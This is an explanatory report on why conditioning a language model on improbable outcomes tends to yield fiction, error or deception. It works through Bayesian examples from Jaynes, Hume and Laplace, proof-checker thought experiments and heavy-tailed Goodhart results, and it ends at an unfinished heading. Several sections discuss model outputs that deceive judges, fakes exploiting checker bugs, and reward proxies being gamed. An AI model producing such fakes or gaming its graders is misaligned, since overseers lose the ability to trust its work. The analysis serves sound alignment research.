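# Why generative models meet improbable requests with fiction, error or deception

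## What it means to condition a generative model

A generative model is a program that has learned a probability distribution from data and can draw new samples from it. A large language model does this with text. Conditioning such a model means requiring its output to meet some criterion, such as continuing a given opening or passing a test. If the model's ordinary output often meets the criterion, little can go wrong. If it almost never does, as with a request for the solution to a famous open problem, the samples that qualify may not be what anyone intended. A text that looks like a solution could be a real one, but it could also be fiction, an honest mistake or a fake, and any of these may be far more common than real solutions. This problem matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because some researchers there hoped to get useful research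 out of language models by describing the research they wanted.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 continue a document headed "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, then gave general advice about defining a system's goals. Next, the researchers put "ARC Technical Report" before the same heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit). This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, then outlined what the report would cover.

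GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and the example has no bearing on what current systems can solve. It shows that three words of context can move a model from disclaiming a solution to claiming one, but little more. Each output is one sample at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable next word, so the pair doesn't measure how probable either kind of text was. Hubinger and colleagues report that both were first attempts, but also that they had dropped an earlier version, with a future date in the heading, after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. OpenAI had also trained the model on human feedback, so it is an imperfect example of a pure text predictor. The second text only claims to contain a solution, and we can't tell from that claim whether the rest would be the model's best attempt at one or just the sort of text that follows such claims.

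### The base distribution

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the result a base model in *The Persona Selection Model*. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a distribution π₀(x) over all texts x.

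A model's base distribution is its distribution over outputs before anyone applies a request or selection. The term is relative to the request or selection being considered. If someone draws a thousand answers from a finished assistant and keeps the best, the base distribution is the assistant's own, which reflects all its earlier training.

High probability under π₀ means that a text is typical of the collection. It does not mean that the text is good or true. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a blog post from 2022, has a neat illustration: a request for a lot of paperclips gets you a story about someone buying paperclips at a shop, because that is the likeliest way for a lot of paperclips to come up. Conditioning keeps this preference for the ordinary. If C is the condition, the conditioned distribution is

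π(x | C) = π₀(x) / π₀(C) for texts that satisfy C, and 0 for all others,

where π₀(C) is the total base probability of the texts that satisfy C. Every text that qualifies keeps its odds against every other text that qualifies.

### Four ways to impose a condition

The simplest way to condition a generative model is with a prompt. The user fixes the opening tokens and the model samples the rest. In 2021 researchers turned a base model into a rough assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Marks and colleagues describe this as conditioning in the ordinary sense of probability theory. But a prompt can only fix particular words, and only as many as fit in the model's input.

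Filtering instead conditions on properties of the sample. One draws samples until a judge accepts one. The judge may be a person, a learned scoring model, a test suite or a proof checker. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and it yields exactly the formula above, with C standing for "the judge accepts". If only one sample in a million passes, the first success takes a million draws on average.

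The third way is fine-tuning, which continues training on texts that already meet the requirement. This lets developers supply far more evidence than would fit in a prompt. According to the persona selection model, each training pair of an input and a wanted reply makes the model more likely to simulate characters who would have replied that way and less likely to simulate characters who would not. Fine-tuning is less exact than filtering, because the new distribution may not be the old one restricted to C.

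Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that outputs with a high reward r(x) become more frequent. Left to itself, this has a degenerate optimum. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. A common remedy is to subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's distribution π moves away from π₀. Training then maximises

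(average of r(x) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts drawn from π, and β sets the price of moving away. The distribution that maximises this is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for r(x), put the result into the objective, and the objective turns into β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at π = π*.

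This is a soft form of conditioning. A hard condition multiplies each base probability by one or zero before renormalising. In Korbak and colleagues' example of a chatbot that must never swear, texts with a curse word drop to zero probability and all the others keep their relative probabilities. With a KL penalty, the multiplier is exp(r/β), which is above zero for any finite reward. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes a yes-or-no reward for training on mathematics and code, in which an answer earns 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. If one base sample in 1,000 passes, the optimal model under this reward would pass 0.27% of the time at β = 1, about 13% at β = 0.2, and about 96% at β = 0.1. As β shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the hard condition. The formula is exactly Bayes' rule when β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the text has the wanted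 property.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two outputs with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the base distribution, whatever the value of β. If a checker gives full marks to both sound proofs and a certain kind of fake, and the fakes were fifty times as common in the base distribution, they are still fifty times as common at the optimum.

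All of this describes the optimum, which real training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and mention a regularity in training runs that it does not explain. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that assistants still behave like a conditioned base model after heavy reinforcement learning.

### Inferring causes from observations

What comes next in a text depends on who wrote it, what they knew and why they wrote it. A good predictor of text therefore has to represent, in some form, the probabilities of these hidden causes. Hubinger and colleagues picture the predictor as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that influence one another, in which states of the world lead to the observed text. Fixing the text changes the probabilities of the states behind it, a step they call back inference. They offer this as a way of thinking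 about predictors and don't claim that the model contains such a diagram.

Back inference can go from later events to earlier ones. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. The inference also depends on what information the model has. Suppose we observe that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little data on him might favour the explanation that he went home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, and given that information, the family explanation becomes much less likely and an earthquake becomes a serious possibility.

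However, a user can condition a generative model only on observations. An earlier report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, on how to extract what a predictor internally represents, gives the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A user can ask the predictor for futures in which the camera shows the diamond, but in some of these a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens. The user can't ask for futures in which the diamond is really there, because facts about the vault reach the predictor only through the camera. Hubinger and colleagues call a condition on what the camera shows an "observation conditional". For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that collects text for training. A prompt can establish that a document is labelled a proof, or carries a certain date or web address, but not that the label, date or address is accurate.

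The same is true of filters and rewards, because a judge's verdict is also an observation. The gap between verdict and fact depends on the judge. It is very small when a proof checker accepts a formal proof, and wide when a person rates pictures for beauty. High ratings are consistent with a beautiful world, but also with pictures made to suit that person's taste or made by someone trying to flatter. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) makes this point using the formula for π*, treating a reward as a product of several classifiers, one for each property that raises the score. Some of these properties are unintended, but they tilt the distribution just as the intended ones do.

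### Explaining away

When an observation has several possible causes, evidence for one of them lowers the probability of the others. This is explaining away, and wet grass is the stock example. Say that it rains on 20% of nights, that the sprinkler runs on 10% of nights independently of the rain, and that either one is sure to wet the lawn while nothing else does. The lawn is dry only if both fail, which happens on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of nights, so it is wet on 28%. Someone who finds it wet should put the probability of the sprinkler at 0.10/0.28, or 36%. If they then hear that it rained, the figure falls back to 10%. Rain does nothing to stop the sprinkler; it just leaves the wet grass with no need of one. (*A Brief Introduction into Bayesian Networks* works the example with other numbers, and there the sprinkler falls from 0.43 to 0.19.)

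Texts work the same way. A page that presents a solution to a major problem is some evidence that a solution exists, but it loses most of its value as evidence if the page turns out to come from a novel. How much each explanation gains or loses depends on its base probability, and when a request is improbable, the base probability of a real solution is low.

Something much like explaining away happens when real models are trained. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to school mathematics problems, and the model picked up both habits. When they put the line "You always speak in Spanish" before the same answers in training and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

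They tried the same thing with data that makes a model broadly malicious, such as examples of insecure code. The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the spread of malice. For the insecure code, a longer prompt telling the model that its code often has a subtle error also worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the line about malice explains away the apparent ill intent in the data. They leave a fuller account of the mechanism to later work, and some prompts at test time could still bring out the bad behaviour, so the evidence supports the probabilistic reading but doesn't settle it.

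### Fiction, error and deception

The 2022 post on conditioning uses a time machine from a Harry Potter fan novel to show how an outcome can meet a condition in the wrong way. Someone expects a note from their future self with the password to a system, and plans to alter the note before sending it back unless the password is right. A history in which the note gives the right password is consistent, but so is one in which it reads "Do not mess with time", and the second requires a simpler world.

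The genuine explanation for why an output meets the condition is that it has the quality the user wanted. Any other explanation is a rival. When the condition is a high score on a noisy test, one rival is luck. For texts that make claims, the three main rivals are fiction, error and deception, which differ in how the author relates to the content.

In fiction, nobody asserts the content. A novelist who gives a character a cure for cancer is neither lying nor making a medical mistake. Parodies, exam exercises and invented sample documents also count as fiction here. In error, someone asserts the content and believes it but is wrong, like a mathematician who publishes a proof without noticing a gap in it. In deception, someone who doesn't believe the content makes it look true, using features chosen to persuade.

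The same text can be fiction, error or deception. A document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" might be a prop in a story, the work of a researcher who has overlooked a flaw, or a plan by someone who knows it is flawed and wants readers to adopt it anyway. For a base model, the deceptive author is the kind of author, human or AI, that the text makes probable, and need not exist.

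Refusal differs from fiction, error and deception. When a model declines or replies that it has no solution, its output does not appear to meet the condition, and a competent judge will reject it.

Lack of ability is a fact about the model, not an explanation of any one output. A model lacks an ability when genuine successes have next to no probability under any condition a user could practically impose. Such a model may refuse, fail visibly or produce one of the rivals, but an able model can also produce a rival. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a predictor with superhuman skill at a task would still not display it if the prompt described a situation in which nobody could plausibly have that skill.

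By these definitions, GPT-3.5's first answer was close to a refusal, because it dropped the claim in its own title. The second answer claimed a full solution. Whether it counts as fiction, error or deception depends on what kind of author the model's probabilities favoured at that point, and we can't tell that from the text alone.

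## How improbability selects among rival explanations

When an output meets an improbable condition, its possible explanations compete as the rain and the sprinkler did for the wet lawn. To see which one wins, sort every text a model could produce by how it would have come about: as genuine work, fiction, error, deception, or whatever else it takes to cover all cases without overlap. Let P(h) be the share of the base distribution that belongs to explanation h. This is the prior probability of h. Let P(C | h) be the fraction of those texts that meet the condition C. Multiplying the two gives the share of the base distribution that belongs to h and also meets C. Since conditioning preserves the odds among the texts that qualify, the probability of h afterwards is

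P(h | C) = P(h) · P(C | h) / P(C),

where P(C) is the sum of the same product over all the explanations. This is Bayes' rule. An explanation's weight is its prior probability times the probability that it would produce the condition. To compare the genuine explanation with a rival, divide one weight by the other:

P(genuine | C) / P(rival | C) = [P(genuine) / P(rival)] · [P(C | genuine) / P(C | rival)].

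The crossover point is where this ratio falls to one. Beyond it, the rival is more probable than the genuine explanation.

P(C) cancels out of the comparison, so the rarity of a condition doesn't favour any explanation by itself. It matters only through the two ratios on the right. Usually a condition is rare because genuine successes are rare, which makes the ratio of priors small. The comparison then depends on how much more probable the condition is under the genuine explanation than under its rival.

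### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a famous illustration in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook. In 1954 Soal and Bateman published an experiment in which Mrs Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. Someone with no such power should be right one time in five, or 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410 correct guesses. Her success rate was only 25.36%, but that is 25.8 standard deviations above what chance predicts.

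Compare two explanations: that she was guessing at random, with success rate p = 0.2, and that she was telepathic to exactly the extent observed, with success rate f = 0.2536. If she was telepathic to that extent, the probability of exactly 9,410 correct guesses is about 0.005, which is ordinary for one particular count out of so many. Under chance it is around 10⁻¹³⁹. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(n·D), where n is the number of trials and

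D = f · ln(f/p) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.0085.

D is the KL divergence between the observed and expected success rates. Multiplied by 37,100 it comes to about 314, so the data favour telepathy over chance by a factor of e³¹⁴, or about 10¹³⁶. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives e³³³, which is too large by more than eight orders of magnitude. Jaynes takes this as a warning against using it so far out in the tail.)

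Almost no prior could outweigh such a factor. Jaynes put his prior odds for extrasensory perception at one to ten billion, and telepathy would still be about 10¹²⁶ times as probable as chance. Yet he did not believe in Mrs Stewart's powers, and neither do most people who hear the story.

The calculation is wrong because it includes only two explanations. Someone may have made mistakes in the records, Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror that the experimenters didn't notice, or the experimenters may have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", although an honest mistake in the records counts as error in this report. He thinks one could easily list perhaps a hundred such explanations. Any of them could produce the published figures about as easily as real telepathy could, so the data can't distinguish them from telepathy, and their relative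 probabilities depend on the priors. If a reader gives all the deception explanations together a prior of one in a thousand (my figure, not Jaynes's), deception is ten million times as probable as telepathy.

The factor of 10¹³⁶ still favors telepathy over chance, but it now favors deception over chance as well. Each further correct guess makes chance less believable but doesn't change the odds between deception and telepathy. A higher score would therefore only have made readers surer of deception. According to Jaynes, advocates of telepathy will not persuade scientists until they bring the total prior probability of deception, by every mechanism, below that of telepathy. He admits that his model is crude because it treats the trials as independent, but he doesn't think a better one would change the conclusion. Later investigations of Soal's experiments also pointed to deception.

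Jaynes and his student G. L. Bretthorst had a new method of estimating frequencies in noisy signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought that colleagues would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but they did not believe this one because it seemed more probable that the pair were charlatans than that any method could be so good. Claiming a larger improvement would not have helped. Giving away the computer programs did help, because doubters could then try the method on data of their own choosing, a test that a charlatan's method would very probably fail.

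### Hume, Price and Laplace on testimony

The argument is much older than Jaynes. In "Of Miracles" (1748), the philosopher David Hume considered a witness who says he saw a dead man come back to life. Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the witness "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened. His maxim was that testimony can't establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous. *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’* (Millican, 2025) credits Hume with an early grasp of the importance of base rates. Screening for rare diseases is difficult for the same reason. If a disease affects one person in a million and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time, about a thousand healthy people will test positive for every sick one.

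One of Hume's critics was Richard Price, a minister who edited Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes died. Price wrote roughly half of the essay himself (Stigler, 2018, *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*), partly to refute Hume. In his reply to Hume, which John Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Price observed that we often accept very improbable facts on ordinary evidence. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet nobody doubts the newspaper that prints it. If we rejected every report of an event less probable than a mistake by the newspaper, we could never believe who had won.

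Price is right about the lottery, and the posterior-weight rule agrees with him. Say that there are 10,000 tickets and that the newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. I hold ticket 4,207 and read that it has won. There are two explanations:

- My ticket won and the newspaper got it right: 1/10,000 × 0.99, or 99 in a million.
- Another ticket won and the newspaper printed mine by mistake: 9,999/10,000 × 0.01 × 1/9,999, or one in a million.

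So I can be 99% confident that I won, even though a mistake by the newspaper is a hundred times as probable as my winning. Millican explains that Hume's maxim compares the wrong things, because the relevant figure is the probability of this particular false report. A mistaken report could give any of 9,999 wrong numbers, so the improbability of my number counts equally against my winning and against the newspaper printing it by mistake.

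But Price drew too general a lesson from this. He held that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth", and applied this to someone drawing a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one. Price thought that if a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports a black ball, the odds are nine to one that it was black. But suppose the witness makes mistakes at that rate whichever colour is drawn. A true report of black then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Since any mistake about a white ball means calling it black, a false report of black has a probability of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. A report of black is therefore true about 8% of the time.

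Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the difference in 1814, in a chapter that Earman also reprints. In each of his cases, the reported event has a prior probability of one in a thousand and the witness lies one time in ten, and the cases differ only in the lie the witness tells.

| Urn and report | Chance that a lie takes this form | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers; "number 79", from a witness with no stake in it | 1 in 999 | 9/10, or 90% |
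| 1,000 numbers; "number 79", from a witness who gains by saying so | 1 in 9 | 9/120, or 7.5% |
| 999 black balls and one white; "white" | certain | 9/1,008, or 0.9% |

These cases also show when improbability makes a lie the more probable explanation. If the urn holds N balls, one of them white, a true report of the white ball has weight 9/(10N) and a false one has weight (N − 1)/(10N). The weights are equal at ten balls, and with more than ten the report is more probably a lie. For the witness with a stake in number 79, the crossover comes at 82 numbers. For the witness with no stake there is no crossover. His report is as reliable with a million numbers in the urn as with ten, because adding numbers makes the truth less probable but also gives him more false numbers to choose from, so each particular lie becomes less probable too.

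Price recognized that a witness may have a stake in what he reports. He noted that we would readily believe that number 1,500 came up first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although they are equally improbable, because a striking story tempts people to deceive. He also imagined a group of people who have a bet on a certain number. They would doubt someone who knew of the bet and told them that the number had come up, but would believe the same report from a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

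A request to a generative model is like the bet, because the prompt names the wanted result in advance and a text written to look like that result doesn't have to hit on it by luck. A request for a proof of a famous theorem is therefore close to the case of Laplace's white ball. But a request for the prime factors of a very large number is more like the lottery. A faker knows what form the answer should take but has next to no chance of producing the right digits, which anyone can check by multiplication.

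Millican repairs Hume's maxim by saying that testimony can make an initially improbable event more probable than not only if false testimony of that kind is even less probable than the event itself. He warns that this doesn't refute miracle reports in general, because one has to find out how often people falsely report that sort of event. Earman, who criticizes Hume much more harshly, wants a theory of evidence to allow that testimony could establish even a resurrection, while still giving little credit to most such reports in practice.

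Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, argues that a source's good record on ordinary matters can justify some trust in it on an extraordinary one. Earlier calculations treated the ordinary events as known facts, but usually we have only reports of them too. A long run of reports of the ordinary event suggests that exceptions are rare and that false reports are also rare, since otherwise there would have been some false reports of exceptions. In Palonen's model, the estimated rates of exceptions and false reports fall at about the same rate as the run gets longer, so the probability that a single report of the exception is true tends to one half. After three earlier reports of the exception have turned out to be false, the probability for a new one is still about 0.2.

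By this reasoning, if a model has answered many routine questions correctly, its claimed solution to a famous problem would deserve some credence. But this assumes that false reports are as rare for uncommon events as for common ones. Palonen suspects that no other assumption is sustainable. I'm not convinced, because Price's example of number 1 already gives a reason to treat striking reports differently, and a long argument for a new theorem offers far more chances for an unnoticed mistake than a routine exercise does.

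### A document that settles P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on 3 December 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He did not expect to see a solution in his lifetime "by man or machine".

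Say we ask a generative model for a document that solves an open mathematical problem. Applying Bayes' rule requires priors, so we will use invented ones. Suppose that, of all the documents in the base distribution, a fraction 10⁻⁹ are genuine solutions, 10⁻⁴ are sincere but mistaken attempts, 10⁻⁵ are fictional solutions, and 10⁻⁷ are deliberate fakes. The prior for genuine solutions depends on the model's ability as well as the state of mathematics, because a more capable model would produce them more often.

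Now impose three conditions. The weakest is that the document claims to settle the problem, which all four kinds do by definition.

A more demanding condition also requires it to state that experts have looked for a fault for a year and found none. Suppose a genuine solution would include this statement with probability 0.9. Honest authors of wrong proofs could hardly ever make it, so we assign error a probability of 10⁻⁵. A novelist can write it at will but seldom has reason to, so fiction gets 10⁻³. A faker has strong reason to include it, so deception gets 0.1.

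The last condition replaces the statement with a requirement that the document pass a proof checker we run ourselves. We assume that half of the genuine solutions pass, since the rest are not in a form the checker can read. We also assume that honest errors pass at a rate of 10⁻¹², that fiction never passes, and that fakes pass at a rate of 10⁻⁶, because a faker might find a bug in the checker or slip in a subtly different theorem.

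The table shows how many documents of each kind would remain out of a trillion. It also gives the improbability of each condition in bits, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Ten bits is a probability of about one in a thousand.

| Explanation | Claims a solution | Claims it and says experts found no fault for a year | Claims it and passes our proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
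| Genuine | 1,000 | 900 | 500 |
| Error | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| Fiction | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Deception | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Improbability | 13 bits | 25 bits | 31 bits |
| Share that is genuine | 0.001% | 4% | 99.98% |

When a document makes only the bare claim, error is the most likely explanation, accounting for 91% of such documents. Adding the statement about experts removes nearly all the errors and raises the genuine share more than four-thousandfold, but fiction and deception now make up 46% each. Rivals still outnumber genuine solutions because there were 110,000 of them for each genuine one to begin with. Only about one rival in 5,200 would carry such a statement, which leaves 21 rivals for every 0.9 genuine solutions.

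With the proof checker, the genuine explanation is by far the most probable, so the least probable of the three conditions is also the safest. It is safe because the checker makes the rival explanations much less probable but barely affects the genuine one. Improbability alone gives no protection. If one title in a thousand begins with Q, regardless of who wrote the document, then requiring such a title adds ten bits of improbability but leaves each explanation's share of the probability unchanged.

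Laplace made the same distinction with dice. If a man told us that he had thrown a hundred dice and they had all landed on the same face, we would not believe him. If we had been there, examined the circumstances carefully and asked others what they saw, we would accept it, although the event is just as improbable. A proof checker gives us something like that direct view. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a 2026 series on mathematics and AI, explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, which leaves no room for persuasion. The section on honest error discusses how far real checkers meet this standard.

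One objection is that nobody knows the priors. Readers of Fortnow's post disagreed about them. One commenter thought that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in days, and recalled that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres could once have looked just as hopeless, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Educated people have also held priors that were far too low. Jaynes mentions meteorites, which they dismissed as folklore until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to study. Laplace was among those who changed their minds.

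This objection affects the three conditions to different degrees. With the bare claim, the prior for a genuine solution would have to be 100,000 times higher before genuine solutions overtook errors. With the statement about experts, it would have to be only about 11 times higher to overtake fiction and deception, so people who reasonably disagree about the prior could reach opposite conclusions. A good check such as the proof checker is most useful when the prior is disputed, because with it the genuine explanation stays ahead of deception unless its prior is cut to a five-thousandth of its value or less. It would also stay ahead if the prior were unchanged but the fakes' pass rate rose from one in a million to nearly one in 200.

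### When more agreement means less confidence

Changing the statement about experts to ask for three years without a fault instead of one makes the evidence on the page look stronger, but it lowers the share of solutions that are genuine. If a tenth of the genuine solutions drop out each year, perhaps because some expert raises a mistaken objection, 729 of the original 1,000 are left after three years. A novelist or a faker who is prepared to write "one year" can just as easily write "three", so the genuine share falls from 4.1% to 3.5%.

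Agreement is strong evidence when the sources are independent. Laplace considered two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred numbers. The probability that they are right is 2,079/2,080, because if both were lying, they would have had to pick the same wrong number by chance. Laplace added that this assumes they have no secret agreement.

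Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, asked what happens when there is a small chance of something like a secret agreement, using a police line-up as their main example. They took their error rates from an experiment with mock witnesses, in which a witness picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assume that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, and that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

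After k witnesses have all picked the suspect, the weights are:

- fair line-up, guilty suspect: 0.495 × 0.52ᵏ
- fair line-up, innocent suspect: 0.495 × 0.133ᵏ
- biased line-up: 0.01 × 0.9ᵏ, divided equally between guilty and innocent.

The first three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 79%, then 92%, then 94%, which is the maximum. In a fair line-up, unanimous identification becomes unlikely much faster for an innocent suspect than for a guilty one. A fourth witness lowers the probability of guilt to 92%, and with ten it is below 60%. It falls because the chance that all k witnesses pick the suspect shrinks as 0.9ᵏ in a biased line-up, which is slower than the 0.52ᵏ for a guilty suspect in a fair one. Witnesses should disagree fairly often even when the suspect is guilty, so a long unanimous run is a sign that something is wrong with the line-up. From the eighth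 witness on, bias is the most probable explanation, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt.

Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are less convincing than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish courts that a defendant went free if all the judges, normally 23 in a capital case, voted to convict.

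The exact curve depends on the strong assumptions that the line-up is either perfectly fair or badly biased and that bias affects all the witnesses alike. Gunn and colleagues also work through a parallel example, in which laboratory tests of the clay are used to tell whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. They note that in this case, if the faulty test still carries a little information, confidence falls for a while and then recovers as results accumulate.

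Automatic checks can also have a hidden failure of this kind. Cryptographic software often has to establish that a number is prime. Each round of a common method, the Rabin–Miller test, catches a composite number at least three times in four, so 64 independent rounds should let one through with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues point out that a stray memory error can change the program so that it accepts every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that stays in memory for a month. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended failure rate, and further rounds can't reduce it because they all run on the same damaged program. Error-correcting memory removes most of the risk.

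The same goes for the proof checker in the P versus NP example. If a fake proof gets through by exploiting a bug, it will get through every time we run that checker. Running a second, separately written checker would be more useful, as long as it doesn't share the bug.

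## Selecting for high scores: quality, luck and measurement error

A proof is either valid or not, but most qualities people want in a model's output come in degrees. A judge scores each output, and the user asks for one that scores above some threshold t. Raising t makes this condition more improbable and also changes why outputs meet it.

We can write an output's score U as the sum of its true quality V and an error X. X covers anything that moves the score away from the quality, such as a tired judge or a flattering style. We measure V and X from their averages, so a typical output has V = 0 and X = 0. We want to know E[V | V + X > t], the average quality of outputs that score above the threshold t.

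### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow normal distributions. Among outputs with score u, the average quality is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If quality and error vary equally, quality makes up half of a score on average, however high the score. In a normal distribution, each further step from the mean reduces the probability by a larger factor, so two moderate deviations are much more likely than one extreme one. With standard deviations of 1, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to be three points of quality plus three of error as six points of quality and no error.

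Selecting by score is inefficient in this case, but stricter selection always raises average quality. The top 1 in 1,000 outputs by score have an average quality of 2.4, and the top 1 in a million have 3.5. Selecting directly on quality would give averages of 3.4 and 4.9. With a worse judge, whose errors have three times the standard deviation of quality, quality accounts for a tenth of the score instead of half, however high the score is.

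### Heavy-tailed errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the 2023 blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa found that how badly this can go depends on how common extreme errors are. Extreme values of a heavy-tailed quantity, such as income or financial returns, are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution.

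Suppose the quality of outputs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge scores 99% of them exactly right but overrates the other 1%. Among the overrated outputs, the error exceeds x points with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, so one in a hundred of them is overrated by more than ten points.

| Score required | Outputs that pass | Share of those that are overrated | Their average quality |
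|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 15% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.31% | 56% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.084% | 96% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.046% | 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.010% | nearly all | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.0025% | nearly all | 0.1 |

Setting a low minimum score works well. But above a crossover point just below 3, an output that passes is more likely to be overrated than correctly scored. Raising the minimum further lowers the average quality of the outputs that pass, and at a minimum of 20 they are on average hardly better than an output picked at random.

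These figures come from a formula that holds whenever V is standard normal and X is independent of it, and which follows from integrating by parts:

E[V | U > t] = f(t) / P(U > t),

where f is the probability density of the score. The right-hand side is the rate at which passing outputs drop out as the threshold rises. With normal errors this rate keeps growing, so quality does too. With errors that have an exponential tail it levels off, and average quality levels off with it. With the errors in the table it falls towards zero, because there is almost always something scoring a bit higher.

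Thomas and Kwa's general result doesn't need V to be normal. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A very high score needs a very large V, a very large X, or a substantial amount of both.
2. When errors are heavy-tailed, one extreme value is much more likely than two substantial ones.
3. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the extreme value is almost certainly the error.
4. Once the error is that large, extra quality makes almost no difference to whether the output passes. In the example, an overrated output of average quality needs an error above 100 to score 100. One extra point of quality lowers this to 99, which makes passing only 2% more likely. So the outputs that pass have nearly the same spread of quality as the outputs in general.

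Normal errors differ most at step 4, where they give good outputs a very large advantage. If an output needs an error of at least 10 standard deviations, one extra point of quality lowers this to 9, which is nearly 15,000 times as probable.

The proof in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel, divides the possible values of V into four ranges. Very low values are too rare to matter. Around the average, X's tail is so flat that conditioning leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged. Intermediate values require both V and X to be large, and values near t require V to reach the threshold with almost no contribution from X. The contributions from these last two ranges become negligible as t grows.

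The theorem assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. X must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. V's tail must also be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, E[V | U > t] returns to the base average as t goes to infinity, so in the limit, selecting for high U does not raise the average V. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

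They also prove that, conversely, average quality grows without bound if quality has no upper limit and the probability of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with that of an error above t as t grows. If quality and error are both heavy-tailed, the one with the heavier tail generally determines the result.

Thomas and Kwa were thinking of alignment research, which one could try to produce by sampling documents at random and keeping those that people rate very highly. Whether this yields good research depends on the tail of the rating errors, so they recommend finding a judge whose errors are light-tailed. This is hard to establish, because someone who tested the judge in the table on a few hundred ordinary outputs would find it right about 99 times in 100 and would probably consider it excellent.

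*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) estimates how narrowly one can safely select for high scores when errors have thick tails. If the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These are rough guides, because a correlation gives little information about the tails.

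### When errors depend on quality

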